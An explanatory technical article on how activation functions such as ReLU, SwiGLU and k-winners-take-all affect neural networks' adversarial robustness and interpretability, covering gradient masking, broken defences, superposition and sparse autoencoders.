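# How activation functions and other low-level design choices affect the robustness and interpretability of neural networks

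## Activation functions, adversarial examples and superposition

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a neural network applies to the values in a layer, usually to each value separately, before the next layer's linear step. Designers choose it mainly so that the network trains well and with little compute. The choice also affects robustness and interpretability, which both matter for safety. Robustness is the network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered the input to fool it. Interpretability is how well a person can work out, from the network's internal values, what it is computing.

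### What a neuron computes

A layer receives a list of numbers, the vector $x$. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights $W$, usually adds a vector of learned offsets $b$, and passes each entry of the result through the activation function $\sigma$. Entry $i$ of the output is

$$\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. A neuron is one such entry: a weighted sum of the inputs, bent by $\sigma$.

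Without a nonlinear activation function between them, extra layers do not expand what a network can compute. Two linear layers in a row compute $W_2(W_1x)$, which equals $(W_2W_1)x$, and $W_2W_1$ is a single matrix. Any number of linear layers reduces to one in the same way, and the offsets only add a constant. Such a network cannot compute even the absolute value of a number, because a straight line with height 1 at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ also has height 1 at $x=0$, where the absolute value is 0. Two neurons with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, compute the absolute value exactly: $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$.

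Classical networks used S-shaped functions such as the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. In the account given in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), ReLU and its variants took over because they made deeper networks practical, and smoother functions such as GELU later became standard in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Four functions recur in research on robustness and interpretability:

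| Function | Formula | $x=-1$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | $\max(0,x)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^x)$ | 0.313 | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 |
| SiLU (sigmoid linear unit, or Swish) | $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)$ | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 |

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus rounds off this corner. Its curvature, the largest absolute value of its second derivative, measures how sharply it still bends. GELU and SiLU are also smooth, but they dip slightly below zero before flattening out on the left. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that GELU is very nearly $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, which is SiLU with a steeper sigmoid.

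A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feedforward layers, which process each position separately. The original feedforward layer multiplied by one matrix, applied ReLU and multiplied by a second matrix. Most recent models use a gated unit instead, and the most common is SwiGLU. In the notation of *Prox* (2026), which treats $x$ as a row vector, a SwiGLU layer computes

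$$\text{FFN}(x)=\big(xW_{\text{up}}\odot\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two weighted sums, $u$ from the "up" matrix and $g$ from the "gate" matrix, and its value is $u\cdot\text{SiLU}(g)$. A gate of 0 switches the neuron off. A gate of 5 multiplies $u$ by about 4.97, and a gate of −1 multiplies it by −0.27. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a SwiGLU neuron can therefore take large values of either sign.

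### What current language models use

Evidence on current practice comes from open models, whose makers publish the architecture. *Prox* lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the users of SwiGLU. Google's Gemma uses GeGLU, a variant that gates with GELU instead of SiLU, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used SwiGLU in all six models of *K2-Horizon* (2026), which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with 26,624 feedforward neurons each, or about 1.7 million in total, which gives an idea of how much there is to interpret. One of the six models also uses softplus, as a gate on attention.

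A known weakness of SwiGLU is that the neuron's value approaches $x^2$ when $u$ and $g$ are both large and close to the same number $x$. *PowLU* (2026) traces outliers in training to this growth, and they do more harm when training stores numbers at low precision. Several developers now limit the range of these values. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its SwiGLU as "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection". According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek restricted the linear part to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate part at 10 throughout training. The company found that this removed outliers and steadied training without hurting performance.

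Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3 and replaced the function. The July 2026 announcement by Kimi (2026) names a "Sigmoid Tanh Unit", and *GC-MoE K3* (2026) has the formula:

$$\big[4\tanh(g/4)\,\text{sigmoid}(g)\big]\big[25\tanh(u/25)\big].$$

For small inputs, $4\tanh(g/4)$ is close to $g$ and $25\tanh(u/25)$ is close to $u$, so the unit behaves like ordinary SwiGLU. For large inputs, both tanh terms level off. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no neuron's value can exceed 4 × 25 = 100 in magnitude. DeepSeek's limits imply the same maximum, 10 × 10, but they cut values off abruptly, while Moonshot's level off smoothly.

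Nvidia is the main exception to the use of gating. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU, $\max(0,x)^2$, in its expert layers, the alternative feedforward layers from which the model picks a few for each token. *Training nGPT* (2026), which studies a transformer variant that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length, compares squared ReLU directly with SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached a lower training loss, by a margin that grew with scale to 1%, but ran up to 5% slower.

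These developers say they make such choices to improve training stability, loss and speed. Any gain in robustness or interpretability is a by-product.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual formal version. Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. A changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $f(x')\neq f(x)$ and

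$$\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change, and a robustness figure means little without both $p$ and the limit $\varepsilon$. With $p=\infty$, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change every value by up to $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$, it applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common limit for small colour images is 8/255 with $p=\infty$, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

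The standard way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training lowers the network's loss (a number that measures its error) by adjusting the weights. PGD holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the input. For $p=\infty$, one step is

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the permitted range. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves each pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction and then pulls back any pixel that has gone too far. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon=0.04$ and $\alpha=0.01$, and the gradient always points upwards. After four steps the pixel stands at 0.54. The fifth step would take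 it to 0.55, and the projection returns it to 0.54. Stevinson and colleagues ran 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ and restarted the search five times, since a single run can get stuck.

The activation function affects the gradient that PGD uses to search for adversarial examples. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input contains a product of activation slopes along every path through the network, so a neuron whose slope is zero passes no gradient back. An activation function with large flat regions can thus prevent PGD from finding adversarial examples that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

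The most widely used defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the training procedure. Madry and colleagues, who established PGD as the standard attack, wrote it in 2018 as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a large network, so in practice training runs a few PGD steps on each batch and treats the result as the worst case. With ten steps, each update takes roughly eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Because adversarial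 training relies on gradients with respect to the input, the shape of the activation function can help or hinder the defender as well as the attacker.

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack. A test with PGD gives only an upper bound, because a better search might break more inputs, and a badly chosen step size can make a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would not have to choose such settings, and it has become the standard test. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. A third looks for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients,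 and is included largely because of gradient masking. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. An attack designed for a particular defence can sometimes reduce accuracy below the AutoAttack result.

### Why an elementwise function singles out the neuron axes

The central question for interpretability is where in a layer to look. The values in a layer with $d$ neurons form a point in $d$-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Whether those axes deserve special attention depends on how the network computes the values and what it does with them next.

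In a purely linear stretch of a network, one matrix $W_1$ produces the values $h=W_1x$, and another, $W_2$, multiplies them. Replacing $W_1$ with $RW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2R^{-1}$, where $R$ is any rotation, changes the values in the middle but not the output, because $W_2R^{-1}RW_1x=W_2W_1x$. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for any invertible matrix, including rotations. The axes in such a stretch are arbitrary, so a meaning that someone reads off one of them could vanish in an equivalent network.

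An elementwise activation function breaks the equivalence. For example, ReLU turns $h=(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If $h$ is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41,0)$, which ReLU doesn't change. Rotating it back gives $(1,-1)$. The rotated network computes a different function because ReLU zeroes negative values only along the coordinate axes. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. SwiGLU also creates one, because its SiLU and multiplication both work entry by entry.

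In a transformer, the feedforward neurons therefore have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, does not. Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that meaningful properties line up with single neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers call the properties they look for features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in a layer's values that goes with a concept in two senses: it predicts when the concept is present, and changing it changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Usually the structure is taken to be a direction. A layer's values are then approximately a weighted sum

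$$h\approx\sum_j a_jv_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation, with known exceptions, and most of the methods in the field assume it.

If every feature lay along a neuron axis, a person could interpret the network one neuron at a time. Some neurons do permit this, and researchers call them monosemantic. In image models, for example, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and checked them with several independent kinds of evidence. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues describe one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Polysemantic neurons seem to be especially common in language models. Elhage and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that the network has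 grouped unrelated things in such a neuron, though the neuron could instead track one real property that people have no word for.

Superposition is a proposed explanation. On this hypothesis a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store amounts of red, green and blue. It can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart:

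$$\text{red}=(1,0),\quad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To read off a feature, project the layer's values onto its direction. The result contains an error term, which Stevinson and colleagues write out:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference, the unwanted contribution of other features whose directions overlap with this one. Any two of the colour directions have a dot product of −½. Pure red at strength 1 therefore gives a correct reading of 1 for red, but also −½ for green and for blue. When red and green are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of only ½.

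A ReLU can easily remove negative false readings, which lets toy models store more features than they have dimensions. But a dark red with red, green and blue strengths of (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths of (1, ⅔, ⅔) map to the same point, so no readout can tell them apart. This ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are present at once. More generally, superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. The original strengths must also remain approximately recoverable, a condition that Stevinson and colleagues include in their definition of superposition.

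Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two SwiGLU neurons might represent two features with directions $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features. But there are as many dimensions as features, and the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. The neurons are polysemantic only because the features are rotated away from the axes, so a method that addresses a shortage of neurons would not help. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result of this kind, in which Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

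Researchers disagree about how common superposition is in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues call it the norm in widely deployed architectures. They point to ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and to Llama 3 8B, which computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096. Barez and colleagues hold that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Both output layers do have more outputs than input dimensions, but their features are known in advance. Nobody has a list of the features in a network's middle feedforward layers, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the number of neurons. By contrast, researchers observe polysemanticity directly.

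### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along unknown directions, one response is to search for them after training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that does this. Its encoder $E$ turns a layer's values $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z=E(h)$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from that list. Researchers train the pair to minimise

$$\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

averaged over a large sample of text. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values in $z$ and pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the push. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, and the matching column of the decoder is its direction. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a list eight times as long would hold 32,768 candidates, only a few of them active at a time.

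The natural penalty for sparsity would be the number of nonzero entries in $z$, but this count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. Researchers penalize the sum of the absolute values instead. The autoencoder could lower this sum without making $z$ sparser by shrinking every entry and enlarging the decoder's columns to match, so researchers fix the length of the columns.

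Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from language models, many of them far easier to interpret than single neurons. Barez and colleagues note that the method can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so its success is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. Another response to polysemantic neurons is to change the architecture before training so that features line up with neurons from the start. The activation function is an obvious part to change.

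A new activation function can raise a network's robust accuracy or its share of readable neurons without making the network more robust or interpretable. An attack may fail because its gradients have vanished, and neurons may become readable because the features that are hard to interpret have moved to parts of the network that nobody examined. Evaluating a design therefore means checking whether the property itself improved or only its measurement, and how the change affected accuracy, loss and computing time. Even small differences can matter, and in *Training nGPT* a gap in training loss of about 1% was part of the case for switching to SwiGLU.

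## Activations that hide the gradient: saturating units and k-winners-take-all

Gradient masking often happens by accident, but some researchers have proposed activation functions that flatten or break the gradient as a defence. Two such designs, from 2017 and 2019, scored well in their designers' own tests. Other researchers then attacked them with methods that did not rely on the raw gradient, and little or no robust accuracy remained.

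### Saturating networks

A sigmoid neuron saturates when its input $z$ is far enough from zero that its output is close to 0 or 1. Its slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $z=0$ and falls below 0.00005 by $z=10$. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to keep most of their neurons saturated. They took the idea from dendrites, the branching input fibres of biological neurons, whose switch-like responses limit how many inputs a neuron can simply add up. A common explanation for adversarial examples is that networks sum many inputs with small weights, so many tiny changes in the right direction add up to a large one. Nayebi and Ganguli expected switch-like neurons to stop small changes from spreading through the network.

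They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_i\phi_c(h_i^l),$$

where $h_i^l$ is the input to neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and $\phi_c$ is large when the neuron is outside its flat region. For a sigmoid they used the slope itself, and for ReLU they used $\max(0,h)$, which pushes neurons below zero.

The main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD reduced to one full-size step, $x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_xL)$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary three-layer sigmoid network had 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 81.71%, and the saturation penalty to 94.43%, with accuracy on unaltered digits almost unchanged at 97.01%. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to multi-step attacks.

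A function can have a slope near zero at one input and still change sharply within the range open to the attacker. For example, if a neuron computes $\sigma(1000(x-0.6))$ and the pixel value is $x=0.7$, the input to $\sigma$ is 100, the output rounds to 1, and a computer evaluates the slope as exactly 0. FGSM uses the sign of the slope, which is also 0, so it leaves the pixel unchanged. Yet lowering the pixel to 0.45, which the limit allows, would switch the output from 1 to 0.

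Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found this problem when they trained their own saturated networks. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of input-gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged.

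Brendel and Bethge instead computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids. In the one-neuron example, scaling the input down by a factor of 20 gives an output of 0.993 but a slope of 0.33. The attacker now knows to lower $x$, and the resulting input also fools the original neuron. Using gradients from the less steep copy cut the saturated sigmoid network's accuracy under FGSM from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar rescaling of the output layer cut the accuracy of a saturated ReLU network from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli. But their own networks showed the same apparent robustness, which came from rounding.

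### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, disrupted the gradient on purpose. They knew that attackers had learned to approximate hidden gradients, so they tried to make the gradient undefined at a dense set of inputs. The aim was a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced ReLU with a function, k-WTA for short, that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero:

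$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whether a neuron keeps its value therefore depends on the other values in the layer. Xiao and colleagues set $k$ as a fixed share $\gamma$ of the layer's width, so with $\gamma=0.1$ a layer of 1,000 values keeps 100. Others use similar functions to save computation or make neurons easier to interpret, and neither goal requires hiding the gradient.

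Suppose a layer has the four values $(3,\ 2.01,\ 2.00,\ -1)$ and $k=2$. The output is $(3,\ 2.01,\ 0,\ 0)$. If a tiny change to the input shifts the middle two values by 0.01 each, to $(3,\ 2.00,\ 2.01,\ -1)$, the output becomes $(3,\ 0,\ 2.01,\ 0)$. If a neuron in the next layer has weights $(1,5,-5,0)$, its sum jumps from 13.05 to −7.05. With ReLU, the same change moves the sum only from 3.05 to 2.95. The gradient at the first point doesn't reveal the jump, because the third value is switched off there and contributes no slope.

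Xiao and colleagues supported the design with a theorem about a single layer with random weights. Let $m$ be the number of inputs and $\beta$ the squared size of a change relative to the input, counting only the part that alters the input's direction. If the layer's width is at least of order

$$\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta},$$

then a change of size $\beta$ or more alters the set of winners with probability at least $1-2^{-m}$. In wide layers, even small steps therefore cross a jump, and a gradient computed on one side is a poor guide to the other. Training still works, they argued, because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the input changes, and the loss averages over many examples. The theorem concerns how often the winners change. It does not rule out a misclassified input within the attacker's limit.

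They tested the function on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let attacks change each colour value by at most 0.031 (about 8/255). In a ResNet-18 with $\gamma=0.1$, it outperformed ReLU under every gradient-based attack they tried, with and without adversarial training. They also tried a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a different network and applies them to the target. It succeeded less often than the gradient attacks, and they took this as evidence that the network did not show the usual symptoms of masking.

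Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues objected in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that transfer attacks are often weak. Even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. When the researchers ran PGD on the released networks for 400 steps instead of 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the loss around individual images and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient was correct on each plateau but unrelated to the overall trend.

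A staircase has the same property. Each tread is level, so the slope underfoot is zero, but comparing points several steps apart reveals which way is up. Tramèr and colleagues likewise sampled 20,000 random points around the image at each step and averaged over them to estimate the slope of the whole neighbourhood. A hundred steps of this attack were enough to remove nearly all the robust accuracy:

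| Training | Activation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests | Robust accuracy in Tramèr and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the claim for the last network as 50.0%.)

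RobustBench, a public leaderboard that records the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced, lists another k-WTA network, a DenseNet-121. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%. One run of a PGD variant and 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it further, to 7.40%.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested k-WTA against an attacker who can only submit images and read off the predicted class. The attacker labels a set of training images this way, trains a substitute network on those labels and makes adversarial examples on the substitute, where gradients work normally. On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, k-WTA did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse in almost all cases. The paper attributes the small deficit on CIFAR-10 to differences between two software libraries. Xiao and colleagues had reported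 a large advantage for k-WTA under their transfer attack, 62.6% against 18.9% for ReLU without adversarial training, but their attacker did not train the substitute on the defended network's answers.

### Three causes and five warning signs

Before k-WTA appeared, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had identified the general problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven depended on masking the gradient, of which they broke six completely and one partially. They also distinguished three ways a defence can spoil the gradient, with a countermeasure for each.

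Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the network contains an operation that has no usable slope or is numerically unstable. Both k-WTA and the saturated networks fit this description. The countermeasure, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One of the nine defences, stochastic activation pruning, set randomly chosen neurons to zero. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each attack step, and fixing a numerical instability, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, which the attacker can often avoid by rewriting the problem in other variables.

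Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. The longer search should do at least as well unless it is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack, which cannot see the weights, beats a white-box attack, which can. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) used this sign to identify masking in two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF.
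- An attack with no effective limit fails on some inputs. If every pixel can take any value, robust accuracy should be 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one ResNet-20 kept 16% under such an attack, which exposed masking when the attack used the standard cross-entropy loss.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

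Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not catch every case. For example, k-WTA passed its designers' black-box transfer tests, but its accuracy still fell to 0% under attack. Seeing one of the signs is strong evidence that the attack is failing, but their absence is only as informative as the attacks used in the comparison are good.

Spiking neural networks hide the gradient because their neurons either fire or stay silent, so the activation function is a step with zero slope everywhere except at the jump. Training needs an artificial smooth slope, called a surrogate gradient. Testers commonly reuse the training surrogate for the attack, and *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make a network look safer than it is. Its tests try several surrogates on each input until one succeeds. *On the Adversarial Robustness of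 Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes how local training rules can also produce misleading gradients, a cause separate from the three above. It computes the attack's gradients on a surrogate model instead.

### Why adversarial training can make things worse

Adding a masking activation to adversarial training can make a network much less robust than adversarial training alone. With ReLU, adversarial training gave 43.6% robust accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests. With k-WTA, it gave 0.16% under the stronger attack. The ReLU figure might also fall somewhat under a better attack, but standard adversarial training has held up well. RobustBench lists 44.04% under AutoAttack for the network of Madry and colleagues, a larger model.

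The explanation lies in the inner maximum of adversarial training. The perturbation $\delta_{\text{PGD}}$ that stands in for the worst case gives a loss no higher than the true maximum:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}),y\big)\le\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

With an ordinary activation, the perturbations that PGD finds during adversarial training are usually close enough to the worst case for training to be useful. An activation that masks the gradient widens this gap, because PGD follows an uninformative gradient and returns a perturbation that does little harm. The network then learns to classify these weak examples, and the training loss falls even though the network has never trained on the inputs that a better attacker would find. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps in k-WTA could create new adversarial examples close to images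 that the network would otherwise classify confidently.

Athalye and colleagues had seen the same effect with thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The defender could in principle train against the stronger attack, but for k-WTA that attack samples 20,000 points per step, far too many to repeat for each image throughout training. A smooth activation function avoids this problem by giving the training attack a more useful gradient.

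### MeanSparse and other recent designs

Defences of this kind continue to appear, though their designers now test them more carefully. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has already undergone adversarial training and insert an extra function before each activation function. For a channel (one group of related values in a layer) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over the training data, it computes

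$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha s,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $\mu=2$, $s=1$ and $\alpha=0.25$, a value of 2.2 becomes 2, while 2.3 passes through unchanged. The reasoning is that values near the mean are so common that their small variations carry little information. Blocking these variations should do the network little harm while limiting what an attacker can change.

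The function has zero slope around the mean, where values are most concentrated. Because this would obstruct training, Amini and colleagues add the function afterwards. They acknowledged that it masks gradients, which could explain its gains against white-box attacks. In its favour, they reported that it also improved robustness to black-box attacks and that their own adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy only slightly. Under AutoAttack, the method set records on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

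RobustBench has since added results from AutoAttack's two PGD variants combined with BPDA. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard covers two MeanSparse networks and the CIFAR-100 leaderboard one:

| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
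| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the gain from MeanSparse disappears, and the network ends up slightly less robust than the one it was built from. This failure is much milder than k-WTA's, probably because MeanSparse keeps the weights from ordinary adversarial training, and the robustness they provide survives.

So far, only their designers have tested two later proposals. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) sets values to zero under certain conditions. In its tests, white-box attacks still beat black-box ones, as they should. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module that strengthens some activations and weakens others. It reports better results under AutoAttack and an advantage that stays constant as the attack gets stronger. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists neither method.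 MeanSparse had also passed AutoAttack and its designers' black-box tests before BPDA erased its gains, so either method might still fail against an attack built specifically against it.

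## Replacing ReLU with smooth activations in adversarial training

Misleading gradients can ruin adversarial training, so more informative ones might improve it. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that changing the activation function was enough to achieve this. They replaced ReLU with smooth functions and reported much higher robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and no extra computation. Most researchers at the time expected greater robustness to reduce clean accuracy or require more computation.

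### Two gradients in every training step

Adversarial training uses gradients to build the adversarial examples and to update the weights. Both depend on the slopes of the activation functions, and Xie and colleagues conjectured that the jump in ReLU's slope at zero makes both gradients worse.

To test the idea they used parametric softplus, a version of softplus with an adjustable bend:

$$f(x)=\frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

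With the chosen value $\alpha=10$, parametric softplus follows ReLU closely except near zero. When a neuron's input is −0.01, ReLU has slope 0, so the neuron contributes nothing to the gradient, even though raising the input by 0.02 would switch it on. At +0.01 the slope is 1. Parametric softplus has slopes of 0.475 and 0.525 at these points, so a neuron close to switching on still contributes to the gradient. This matters most to an attacker who takes one large step, because they have only the gradient at the starting point to choose its direction.

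The main experiments used ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training used PGD with a single step, the minimum, so it was only about 1.5 times slower than ordinary training. Testing used 200 steps. The perturbation limit was 4/255 with $p=\infty$ for both training and testing, as in all the ImageNet results below unless stated otherwise.

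### Changing only the backward pass

Xie and colleagues first kept ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the network's output, and used the slope of parametric softplus only in the backward pass, which computes gradients. BPDA makes the same substitution to attack a network, whereas here it served to train one. They could apply it separately to the gradient that builds adversarial examples and to the gradient that updates the weights:

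| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ReLU baseline) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Building adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth slope strengthened the attack. A single PGD step with ReLU's own slope left an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with 16.9% accuracy, and the smooth slope lowered this to 12.9%. On an adversarially trained network, the drop was much smaller, from 48.7% to 48.0%. Harder training examples made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

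Better weight updates contributed more. They improved both measures and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so the network was fitting its training examples better. The smooth slope also helped in ordinary training, where it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.8% to 77.0%. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) has since used the same combination in ordinary training, with ReLU in the forward pass and a smooth slope in the backward pass. This combination outperformed GELU on Conv2NeXt, a convolutional network for small images.

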